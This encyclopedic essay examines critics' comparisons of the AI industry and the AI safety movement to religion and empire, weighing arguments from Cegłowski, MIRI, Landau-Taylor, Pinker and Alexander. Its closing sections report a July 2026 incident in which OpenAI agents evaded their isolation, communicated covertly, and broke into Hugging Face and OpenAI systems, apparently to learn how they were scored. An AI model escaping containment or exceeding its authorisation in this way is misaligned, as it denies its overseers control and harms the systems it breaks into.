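# Religious and imperial comparisons as criticism of the AI industry and the AI safety movement

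## What is being compared with religion and with empire

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) have long compared belief in, and fear of, superhuman machines to religion. More recently, some of them have compared the companies that build the largest AI models to colonial empires. The religious comparison mostly concerns people who expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work) and then superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field). Some of these people long for that future and others dread it. The imperial comparison concerns the data the companies take, the workers they pay, and the land and water they use.

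### The companies and the movement that warns about them

The comparisons concern a few companies and the AI safety movement. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI build models of the same class. The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, organisations, donors and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, including human extinction. Some of them work inside these companies and others outside.

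The AI safety movement grew out of the rationalist community and effective altruism (EA). The rationalist community is a network around the web forum LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people to practise better reasoning. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* recounts that Yudkowsky had warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. EA uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and at first it had little to do with AI. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives in distant countries. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to found GiveWell, which measures how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which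 encourages people to give away at least 10 percent of their income. EA took up AI through longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. If future people count morally, and there could be a great many of them, then preventing extinction looks like an excellent use of money.

A few large donors supply much of that money. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gives through Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs, among the principal supporters in the research organisation's funding commitments for 2025. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes a smaller funder,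 Manifund, an open platform that can process a grant in days. Some of the money goes into recruitment. Isaac Barnes May, a scholar of law and religion at Yale, writes in Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* that Open Philanthropy paid undergraduate organisers up to $80,000 a year. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor and its worst embarrassment, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested early in Anthropic, and was sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud in 2024.

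The AI safety movement overlaps heavily with the AI companies. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Former OpenAI researchers, many of them with EA ties, founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was not careful enough about safety. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Karnofsky, who also works there. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, was once Karnofsky's roommate. Neither sibling has identified as an effective altruist. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field's research directions on LessWrong, found that Anthropic was the most connected node in the network.

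Effective altruism and AI safety are still not the same thing. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has received much more of the movement's money for many years. Critics who treat rationalists, effective altruists, safety researchers and Anthropic's management as one body are describing a real network but overstating how much its members agree.

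### The camps

Safety advocates, whom opponents often call doomers, believe that advanced AI might end in catastrophe, but they disagree sharply about the remedy. Yudkowsky wants a legal ban on building superintelligence, while Anthropic builds ever stronger models and argues for caution as it does so. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan described the effect of this split on San Francisco Bay Area parties, at which about half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct.

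Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. One form, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", arose around 2023, partly to mock effective altruism. Supporters such as Guillaume Verdon hold that failing to accelerate is the real danger to humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen is broadly an accelerationist. Brennan thinks Andreessen and the safety advocates differ in more than temperament, because Andreessen expects AI to change life roughly as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect a technology that could kill everyone or rebuild the solar system.

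A third group focuses on harm that is already happening. Ruby Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), points to face recognition that misidentifies Black and brown people, predictive policing that worsens cycles of imprisonment, and hiring software that shuts out disabled applicants. May adds environmental damage and the low-paid workers who sort through disturbing content to make AI systems usable. These critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from present harms. Many of them distrust both doomers and accelerationists. The imperial comparison comes from this group and includes the journalist Karen Hao's argument that AI companies share four features with empires.

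### Four claims in one sentence

Calling something a religion or an empire can make at least four claims: that it resembles one, that it descends from one, that it functions as one, or that the comparison debunks it. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

In a resemblance claim, a critic says that X shares features with religion or empire. Thelot sets out six stages of apocalyptic prophecy (a corrupted world, a warning, a time of trials, a moment when humanity's survival hangs in the balance, a rescue, a perfected world) and fits AI to them. Mass unemployment is the time of trials, and the rescuer is the researcher who solves alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The parallel is recognisable, but Thelot assembles it from different people's opinions, taking the perfected world from optimists and the threat of extinction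 from pessimists. The scheme is also broad enough to fit responses to real dangers. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second, so a prediction's fit with the scheme is weak evidence about whether the predicted danger is real.

A claim of descent is historical, so it needs evidence of people, texts and institutions that passed something on. Likeness alone can't establish it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make such a claim when they trace the race for AGI to a bundle of older ideologies they call TESCREAL. So do scholars of "data colonialism", who hold that taking human data continues the logic of colonial appropriation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision" to start the company, which is proper evidence for one short step in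 such a history.

A function claim holds that a movement or industry does for its members what religion does for believers, or for its rulers what empire did for imperial powers. May makes the religious version using a test from American law. In *Malnak v. Yogi*, a 1979 case about Transcendental Meditation, Judge Arlin Adams proposed deciding whether a belief system is a religion by asking whether it deals with ultimate concerns, offers a comprehensive set of answers, and has outward signs such as ritual or clergy. May answers yes for effective altruism and rationalism, though he concedes that the outward signs are the hardest part. His evidence for them is largely the 10 percent pledge, the same share as a Christian tithe. His case for ultimate concerns and comprehensive answers relies on the idea that our world is a computer simulation. He supports it with the writings of the philosopher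 Nick Bostrom and a remark by Musk, but gives no figure for how many effective altruists believe it. He draws only the modest conclusion that policymakers should listen to believers in AI as they once listened to Quakers on Cold War defence, aware of the beliefs behind the advice.

A debunking claim goes furthest, holding that the beliefs are unjustified because of how people came to hold them. Thelot moves from the similarities to such a claim in a single sentence, concluding that AI warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties. Philosophers have long asked whether that step is legitimate.

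### When the origin of a belief counts against it

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief merely by its origin. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany passed the first public smoking ban, and the tobacco industry later used that origin to argue against bans elsewhere, although smoking causes cancer no matter who first banned it. Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* considers the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, anyone who wants to reject those views must still find a flaw in Marx's reasons. Yudkowsky, whose own movement is now judged this way, discussed the fallacy in *The Genetic Fallacy*, where he repeats the stock example of arguing that the Wright brothers must be liars because flight is a religious idea.

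Yet the origin of a belief does sometimes matter. People at a Ouija board feel a cup spell out what they take to be messages from the dead, but psychologists can explain the movement by tiny muscle motions that the participants don't notice. Hardly anyone who learns this still trusts the messages. A debunking argument succeeds when the process that produced a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true, and the believer has no independent evidence for it. Kahane calls such a process "off-track". The Greek poet Xenophanes had the idea some 2,500 years ago. He argued that people picture gods in human shape because they are human, and that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods like horses. People would therefore picture gods this way whatever the gods were like.

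Even a successful argument of this kind may show only that a belief is unjustified because its source is unreliable. To show that the belief is probably false, the critic would need to trace it to a source that is wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, observes that even a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time.

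To debunk fear of AI, a critic has to show that a taste for apocalypse, or a donor's money, produced the fear and would have produced it even if advanced AI were harmless. A resemblance to the Book of Revelation is not enough. Independent evidence for the fear must also be missing, and for AI risk there is partial evidence. Nobody can observe human extinction in advance, but people can observe AI systems getting out of bounds. Even The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an attack on the movement, accepts that in July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. That incident bears on one step of the argument for catastrophe and leaves the later steps open. The field has also changed its methods. By the count in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, foundations and strategy made up 67 percent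 of its activity in 2005–2013 and 6 percent in 2024–2026, while technical work rose to about 60 percent. Experiments can correct a belief in a way that speculation cannot, although the count does not show whether these researchers would have stopped worrying in response to any result.

Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* raises a further difficulty for debunkers in general. They have to identify the process that produced a belief, and the two sides will describe that process differently. The critic blames an apocalyptic subculture, while the safety researcher cites arguments and experiments. Choosing between those descriptions requires a view about whether the arguments are any good, which is the point in dispute. Srinivasan's account is also uncomfortable for believers, because someone who came to fear AI through LessWrong has to suppose that they were lucky to land among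 people who had got it right. An accelerationist investor is in the same uncomfortable position, having a financial reason to find AI safe whether or not it is.

### What counts as a religion, and what counts as an empire

Much of the dispute is about how to define religion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion*, Kevin Schilbrack distinguishes substantive definitions, which require belief in a special kind of reality, from functional ones, which are based on the role a way of life plays. In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion substantively, as belief in spiritual beings. The sociologist Émile Durkheim counted any system of practices that unites people in one moral community, and the theologian Paul Tillich counted any dominant concern that organises a person's values. Marxism, nationalism and even capitalism can qualify as religions under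 Durkheim's or Tillich's definition, but not under Tylor's.

Superintelligence is hard to classify as religious. Believers attribute to it powers that people once attributed to gods, but they expect engineers to build it out of computer chips. Schilbrack's criterion for religion requires something that is neither empirical nor the product of anything empirical. A superintelligent machine would be both, however great its powers, so it would not meet the criterion.

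Other scholars count features instead of applying a single test. Schilbrack illustrates the method with five: belief in powers beyond the empirical world, ethical norms, worship rituals, a belief that taking part brings benefits, and a sense of being a distinct community. A movement with three of these is a borderline religion, and one with two is at most a "quasi-religion". Effective altruism (EA) clearly has ethical norms. It may also have a sense of distinct community, although one participant at its New York conference in October 2026 told Khaleej Times that the movement rests on values and not on identity. If it has both, EA would be a borderline religion if its giving pledge counted as a worship ritual rather than just a regular payment, but that classification would not settle whether AI is dangerous.

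"Empire" also has narrow and wide senses. In the narrow sense, an empire is a state that rules territory and peoples beyond its own. AI companies govern no territory, so in this sense the word is a metaphor, although a company can rule as an empire does. The English East India Company collected taxes and kept an army in India. In the wider sense, an empire is a powerful centre that takes labour, raw materials or data from weaker places, on terms those places had little part in setting, and keeps most of the gain, whether or not it governs them. Historians use "informal empire" in a similar sense to describe British commercial power in nineteenth-century Latin America. Under the wider definition, an investigator can check the charge against AI companies contract by contract, but many mining, clothing and food companies would also count as empires.

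### Rhetorical methods

Writers on all sides use a few persuasive devices, the easiest of which is borrowed vocabulary. The headline of Strom (2026), *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, suggests both religion and crime. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, used political vocabulary. ABC Color reports that he wrote that AI safety increasingly resembles Marxism-Leninism, with an enlightened vanguard that claims special knowledge of humanity's probable future and restrains everyone else for their own good. The comparison reflects a real political worry, but it would apply equally to epidemiologists, who also use specialist forecasts to justify restrictions for the public's benefit.

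A genealogy of ideas describes a belief by tracing the earlier ideas it came from. It is informative when the author documents each link, but it becomes insinuation when it relies on a disreputable distant source to discredit the belief. Former believers bring knowledge that outsiders lack, but they also bring grievances. Torres, who moved from evangelical Christianity to transhumanism (the project of using technology to overcome the limits of body and mind) and later left that too, embraces the role of former believer and uses the phrase "ardent apostate".

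Comparisons of scale are hard to check. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, told Religion News Service that the technological faith has more influence than most of the world's religions. He may be right, but he gave no way to measure influence.

Guilt by association is the most common tactic in the political fight. The Stanford Review alleges a premeditated campaign for an AI slowdown and cites as evidence grants, past jobs, political donations and accounts on an EA web forum, one dating from 2015. Such ties can show that people know one another and share funders, which readers may well want to know, but a forum account is very weak evidence of a plan and no evidence about what an AI system will do.

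## The argument from failed prophecies of the end of the world

Scholars of religion compared predictions about AI to religious apocalypses before critics used the comparison as an objection. Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, made this comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He worked mainly from popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that people would copy their minds into machines. He compared those books with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts from the centuries around the life of Jesus. He also did fieldwork among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University and users of Second Life, an online virtual world.

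Geraci found four features in both the ancient and the modern texts. The writers divide the world into a good side and a bad one, feel alienated in the world as it is, expect a perfect new world to replace it, and expect to live there in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the bad side is flesh, which forgets, tires and dies, and the good side is mind, which a computer could run indefinitely. The new world is a virtual paradise, and the new body is a machine or a simulation. Ancient Jews and Christians trusted God to bring about the new world, while the modern writers trusted evolution to move intelligence from biology into machines.

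Geraci could call an idea religious without implying that it was false, because he thought the border between science and religion moved from era to era. The writers he studied were also hopeful. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone expects an end, as they did, but without their guarantee of a good outcome, which was much of the comfort that an apocalypse offered its ancient readers. The comparison therefore fits Kurzweil better than Yudkowsky, although later critics applied it to both.

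The anthropologist Beth Singler's *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019) draws on fieldwork, online and in person, among transhumanists and groups preoccupied with superintelligence. She found both hope and dread there, and interpreted them as responses to anxiety about death and the future. Her *"Blessed by the algorithm"* (2020) examines tweets containing that phrase. People used it when a social media feed showed them something good, when their post spread widely, or when a gig-work app sent them a decent job. Singler concluded that they were speaking of the algorithm as a power that grants favour for reasons nobody can see, and that religious habits of thought persist in a culture that considers itself secular.

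Many of those tweets were probably jokes, and people can thank an algorithm without having religious faith in it. Singler's material is good evidence about the language people use for powerful, opaque systems. It has no bearing on whether a future system will be dangerous, and she did not claim otherwise.

### Cegłowski's "Religion 2.0"

In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb that used the likeness as a reason for disbelief. He put the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016), and people still share it. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) introduced it to new readers almost ten years later. He was criticizing Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine smarter than people could escape their control and destroy them.

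Cegłowski first laid out the six premises of the argument he meant to attack. The first three are that thinking minds exist, that they arise from ordinary physics, so engineers could in principle build one, and that minds far smarter than ours are possible. The other three are that computer hardware can still improve a great deal, that an electronic mind would work at electronic speed, and that an AI with almost any goal would try to improve itself in order to reach that goal more effectively. The argument concludes that such a machine would redesign itself faster and faster until nobody could stop it. In Cegłowski's parody, the machine is a joke-telling robot that improves itself over a weekend until its jokes are so good that the human species dies laughing.

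He then judged the idea from what he called the inside and the outside. Someone taking the inside view of a strange claim examines the arguments for it, while someone taking the outside view sets the arguments aside and looks at who is making them and in what setting.

Cegłowski also disputed the argument on its merits. He doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that can be increased, and argued that even if it is, having a lot of it may not bring control. As examples, he said that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus in the 1930s. He also rejected the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any intelligence can have any goal, however simple. The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Cegłowski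 thought complex minds would have complex motives and might have no ambition at all, like a former roommate, the cleverest person he ever knew, who lay around playing World of Warcraft.

His other inside arguments concerned how fast an AI could improve itself. He argued that a surgeon can't become a genius by operating on the part of the brain that does surgery, because brains are too interconnected. Children need years of contact with the world, and an AI might too. Chip designers stranded on a desert island would take centuries to make a chip again, because what we call intelligence is spread across a civilisation. The AI that was succeeding in 2016 consisted of simple neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, with no obvious part that a machine could keep adjusting to make itself smarter.

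One item on his list supports his opponents' argument. He asked how anyone could program a superintelligence with values that stay fixed through thousands of rounds of redesign when we can't even build a secure webcam. That is a reason to doubt anyone can make such a machine safe, and Bostrom would have agreed.

The outside argument made the talk famous. Cegłowski imagines people in robes coming to the door to say that a UFO will arrive in two years. Even if they talk for an hour and you cannot fault them, he argues, you should notice the beads, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and conclude that they are a cult. This advice appealed to him partly because he used to listen to a radio show about the paranormal while driving home at night through the Vermont woods, and would arrive convinced that aliens were about to take him. He credited the blogger Scott Alexander with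 a name for the right response, "epistemic learned helplessness". Someone who has found many contradictory theories convincing in turn should stop treating the feeling of being convinced as evidence.

Cegłowski listed the resemblances to religion under the heading "Religion 2.0". In his account, the AI is all-powerful and all-knowing, and is either benevolent or the Devil. Believers must act now, and they need money. He counted four routes to immortality in the belief system, including medical nanotechnology and brain scanning, and asked what other creed offered four. The talk's synopsis, reposted by the blogger Tim Boucher, compares fear of superintelligence to religious obsession in general, because both direct attention away from this life and towards the next.

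Cegłowski's talk contains two outside arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that believers in AI risk resemble a cult, so listeners should discount what they say. The second is that the belief does harm because it makes programmers grandiose, excuses surveillance on the grounds that AI needs data, and distracts the industry from problems such as people using machine learning to exploit one another. Only the first argument bears on whether superintelligence is dangerous, because the belief could do harm even if the danger is real.

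### The reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), Matthew Gray answered the inside arguments one at a time on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organisation that Yudkowsky founded. Gray argued that an AI without a body could earn money, rent computers and send emails, and could hire someone online if it needed a cat put in a carrier. A program that finds a faster way to calculate can patch itself and restart, whereas a person can't install a better neuron. Corporations are complex organisations, yet they can pursue a simple goal such as profit. Gray accepted the pessimism of the webcam argument and concluded that researchers should look for designs that stay safe despite mistakes, such as systems with limited tasks.

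Gray responded to the outside view by arguing that human psychology is weak evidence about the external world. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and people can tell them apart only by examining their arguments and results. Gray agreed that a claim's resemblance to crank ideas is some evidence against it, but he thought that people who have heard the actual arguments should give that resemblance very little further weight.

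Gray's most general complaint was that the outside view works equally well against true and false ideas. If Norman Borlaug, the plant scientist whose wheat varieties are often credited with saving a billion lives, had announced in advance that he would do so, a sceptic would have pointed out that hardly anyone in history had managed such a thing. The sceptic would have been wrong. Gray wrote that people can safely fail to predict every unprecedented event when experiments are cheap, because someone will run the test anyway, but not when experiments are expensive or fatal.

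Gray and Cegłowski disagree less about logic than about how well listeners can judge arguments. Gray's advice suits someone who can tell a good argument from a bad one, but Cegłowski's point was that he often couldn't, and that clever people are worse at it than they think. A non-specialist who hears Bostrom's case and then Cegłowski's may well be in the same position as Cegłowski. The medical comparison was also awkward in 2017, because AI safety researchers had many arguments and few results. Gray admitted that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was a huge problem, which was close to conceding Cegłowski's claim that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers".

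Cegłowski opens with a story that complicates his conclusion. In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated the risk and found a margin of safety, rather than dismissing the idea because it sounded like the Last Judgement. Cegłowski noted that they could do this because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas nobody has comparable laws for minds. He took that ignorance as a reason to turn to nearer problems, while Gray thought it was a reason to start work early.

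### "The AI Messiah" and the choice of comparison

"The AI Messiah", a 2022 post on effective altruism's online forum, raised this worry. It argued that people have often claimed that a god-like being is coming soon, and that we will have heaven on earth if we prepare properly and perish if we don't, but that such claims have almost never come true. The writer didn't want to talk anyone out of working on AI risk, and accepted that some people had specific evidence, but asked them to notice how messianic they sounded.

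In one reply, a commenter objected to the principle behind the outside view, that you should always defer to how similar-looking beliefs have fared. He argued that anyone who followed it would assume a one in three chance of being asleep at this moment and divide their faith among the world's religions in proportion to their followers, which nobody does. He added that a group that rejects the principle needs habits of thought that reach the truth more often than average if it is still to believe true things. He believed that effective altruists had such habits because they invite criticism and practise forecasting. A doomsday sect would say something similar about itself, but a record of tested forecasts could settle the question in a way that members' confidence in one another could not.

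Another commenter questioned the comparison itself. In 1942 a physicist might have warned that atomic weapons were coming and could end humanity. In January 2020 a doctor might have warned that a new disease would kill millions. In 1519 a scout might have told the Aztec emperor that strangers had landed in enormous boats, and the emperor might have remembered how often his priests had been wrong. On this view, fear of AI resembles fear of invaders with better technology at least as much as it resembles Christianity. Participants in the discussion then noted that there are many historical cases in which newcomers brought ruin and almost none in which good preparation brought paradise.

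The most useful reply was that fear of AI does resemble religious prophecy, but that this may be because people are fitting a real technological risk into the shape of Christianity, by far the most influential messianic story in Western culture. Critics who point out the resemblance may therefore have found a distortion in how people describe the risk, without having shown that the risk is imaginary. This would be a reason to distrust accounts with one god-like machine and one decisive moment, and to take more interest in less dramatic ones in which many AI systems gradually take over economic decisions.

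### What a hundred failures prove

If 100 people had predicted the end of the world and all had been wrong, Laplace's rule of succession would put the probability that the next prediction is right at 1/102, just under 1%. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule for estimating a chance from a short record. Its formula is (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past predictions and s is the number that came true. The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a run of failures never brings the estimate to zero.

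Suppose the next prophet has evidence that is ten times more likely to turn up if the prediction is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, this evidence multiplies the odds by ten, so they rise from 1:101 to 10:101, which is a probability of 10/111, or about 9%. Evidence a hundred times more likely under a true prediction would raise the probability to roughly half. The failed prophecies therefore justify a low starting probability, but evidence can raise it. An outcome with a 9% chance probably won't happen, but few people would board an aeroplane that had a 9% chance of crashing.

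The results so far depend on the figure of 100, which in turn depends on what someone chooses to count. The table applies the same arithmetic, using invented counts, to three different reference classes, which are sets of past cases that one might use to judge a new one.

| What one counts | Predictions | Came true | Laplace's estimate | After evidence ten times likelier if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
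| Every date anyone set for the end | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Movements that expected the end | 100 | 0 | 1% | 9% |
| Warnings of a new weapon, plague or invader | 50 | 3 | 8% | 45% |

A sceptic will favour the top row and a worried researcher the bottom one, and arithmetic alone can't show which is right. The top row treats a sect that reset its date nine times as ten separate tests of the same idea, although its later dates add little evidence to the earlier ones. The bottom row counts disasters short of extinction as successes. Smallpox devastated the Americas and atomic bombs destroyed two cities, but humanity survived both. The 45% is therefore an estimate of the chance of an upheaval of that kind, not of extinction.

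One can also sort predictions by method instead of content. Climate scientists predict grave harm too, and others can check their record. In 2019, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 past projections of global temperature and found that 10 matched what followed. AI forecasters have done worse. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that the field had fallen short of its own researchers' hopes, and in 1992 Japan's expensive Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of intelligent computer ended quietly. Those forecasters expected too much too soon, which is a good reason to distrust their dates but doesn't show in which direction the next forecast will err.

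Predictions of human extinction raise a further problem, because nobody could survive to record a correct one. Anyone who counts past predictions of extinction will find no successes, whether extinction is very unlikely or humanity has merely been lucky. The lack of successes is therefore much weaker evidence against such predictions than it seems. People would witness a UFO landing or Christ's return, so the failure of those prophecies does count in full against the prophets' methods. Failed forecasts of intermediate events count in the same way. If a theory predicts famine in the 1970s as a step towards collapse, people can check whether the famine happened without waiting for the collapse.

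### A century of technological apocalypses

In April 2026, Ben Landau-Taylor offered a better set of cases in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, which looked at the fears that industrial society has had about itself. He mostly left religious prophecy aside. He argued that medieval and early modern Christians who expected the Last Judgement are only a loose match, because they expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, whereas modern people fear that technology will simply destroy civilisation.

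By his account, those fears began quite suddenly after the First World War. In the nineteenth century, British intellectuals had worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. After 1918, nearly everyone who wrote about public affairs thought the next war might end civilisation. The politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932 that European civilisation would be wiped out, chiefly from the air. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. Later generations feared global radiation, overpopulation, exhausted mines, poisoned rivers, nuclear winter (soot from burning cities blocking the sun) and a planet too hot to live on.

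Landau-Taylor described a life cycle that these fears share. Intellectuals identify, usually correctly, something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, with weaker assumptions and careful qualifications. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, and nobody admits a mistake. In his view, the predictions depend on an unjustified leap from "possible in principle" to "soon". He found the same leap in AI forecasts. In a well-known 2020 report on when transformative AI would arrive, the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed a particular route because it was simpler to analyse, though she called it relatively unrealistic. Yudkowsky declines to give dates, which is careful but also makes him hard to prove wrong.

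This is a stronger argument than the one about robes and beads, because its cases involve physics, engineering and respectable experts. But the list mixes false alarms with alarms that people acted on. Landau-Taylor himself explained that rich countries ended the worst pollution by making industry install filters and treat its waste, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The disaster doesn't come when a warning leads people to remove the danger, just as it doesn't when the warning was false. He also counted nuclear winter among the discredited theories, though some climate scientists still defend it. He granted that interwar writers correctly predicted the bombing of cities, although they overestimated its effects.

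Landau-Taylor wrote that technology's power to destroy does grow over time and that each prediction should be examined on its technical merits. He did not claim that the pattern he described refutes anyone. The pattern does justify demanding the complete argument, including the steps by which a dangerous machine would cause human extinction.

### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued publicly about those steps in the autumn of 2026. Alexander, from whom Cegłowski had borrowed the idea of learned helplessness, thinks there is about a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction. He wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow development. In September he challenged Pinker to a debate for money. Pinker refused in an open letter on the website Quillette.

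The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised the letter in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. Pinker argued that scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He admitted that he had underestimated what language models could do and how recklessly companies would release them. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had warned about it. The dangers he took seriously were bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints, and he wanted careful engineering, independent oversight and human control.

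Pinker had also objected that doomers treat intelligence as a sort of power that increases from mice through people to an all-knowing machine. He said real intelligent systems are mechanisms that are good at some problems and bad at others, and that they can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* by pointing to the models' progress. In 2022 critics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, but later models could, and went on to much harder problems. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and political forecasts, and Alexander cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' test scores. He also recalled a 2017 spoof paper arguing that no machine could ever be larger than a human,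 since size has many dimensions. The word "larger" is vague when comparing a tall thin person with a short fat one, but clear when comparing a person with a cruise ship.

Alexander has the stronger case on the trend, which has also made Cegłowski's doubt that intelligence can be increased at all less plausible. But Pinker's point about knowledge still holds, because even a very intelligent system needs time and equipment to find out facts that nobody has yet measured. Rising test scores also don't show that a capable system would want to dominate anyone, which needs a separate argument.

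Neither Pinker's case, which is about what intelligence is and how engineers make things safe, nor Alexander's reply, which is about measured progress, relies on religion. The apocalyptic tone returns in Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026), which takes its title from Tom Lehrer's comic song about nuclear war. Pinker opens with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Alexander helped to write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He notes drily that 2027, the authors' most likely year, is about six weeks away. The remark resembles mockery of a sect whose date is approaching, and it conflates two dates. The authors gave 2027 as the most likely year for building AGI, with medians running from 2028 to 2032, and the killing in their story happens in mid-2030. It will count against them somewhat if 2027 passes without AGI, and a good deal more if 2032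 does.

### Warnings from insiders and an escape in July

In 2016, readers had little evidence for judging warnings about AI beyond the arguments and the people making them. By the autumn of 2026, some of those people were building the technology. In September, a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* was sceptical, mainly because of whose expertise was trusted. It argued that journalists assume the people who make AI know best where it will lead, and ignore critics from outside the industry. It also used some religious vocabulary, describing Stephen Hawking's warnings as prophecies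 that people received with "guru-like gravitas".

Prospect was right that Hubinger's 10% is a judgement, since nobody has comparable cases from which to calculate it. Its suspicion that the industry gains by making its products sound awesomely powerful is plausible for executives, but it explains Coxon less well, because he left his job and called his former employers irresponsible. By then there was also evidence about the systems themselves that did not depend on anyone's motives.

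Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found ways to communicate that OpenAI hadn't anticipated. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

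Several of Cegłowski's arguments look weaker after that. He thought that software on a server would have to persuade people to act for it, but these agents got into another company's systems over a network. He thought an AI might well lack ambition, but the agents went far beyond what anyone had authorised. Above all, he said the subject could not be studied by experiment. Investigators can now read what agents wrote to one another, rerun the conditions and test whether a fix works. Incident reports now support the once philosophical claim that capable systems may pursue a goal in ways their makers did not intend or notice.

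The rest of the argument for extinction still relies on reasoning rather than observed events. METR's investigators thought that the agents acted mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. That fits the old warning that a machine can do harm without malice, but it does not resemble a plan to seize power or hurt anyone. The agents did not redesign themselves to be more intelligent, and people discovered the breach and contained it. Future systems might get better at hiding, or engineers might get better at containing them, and the July episode does not show which will happen first.

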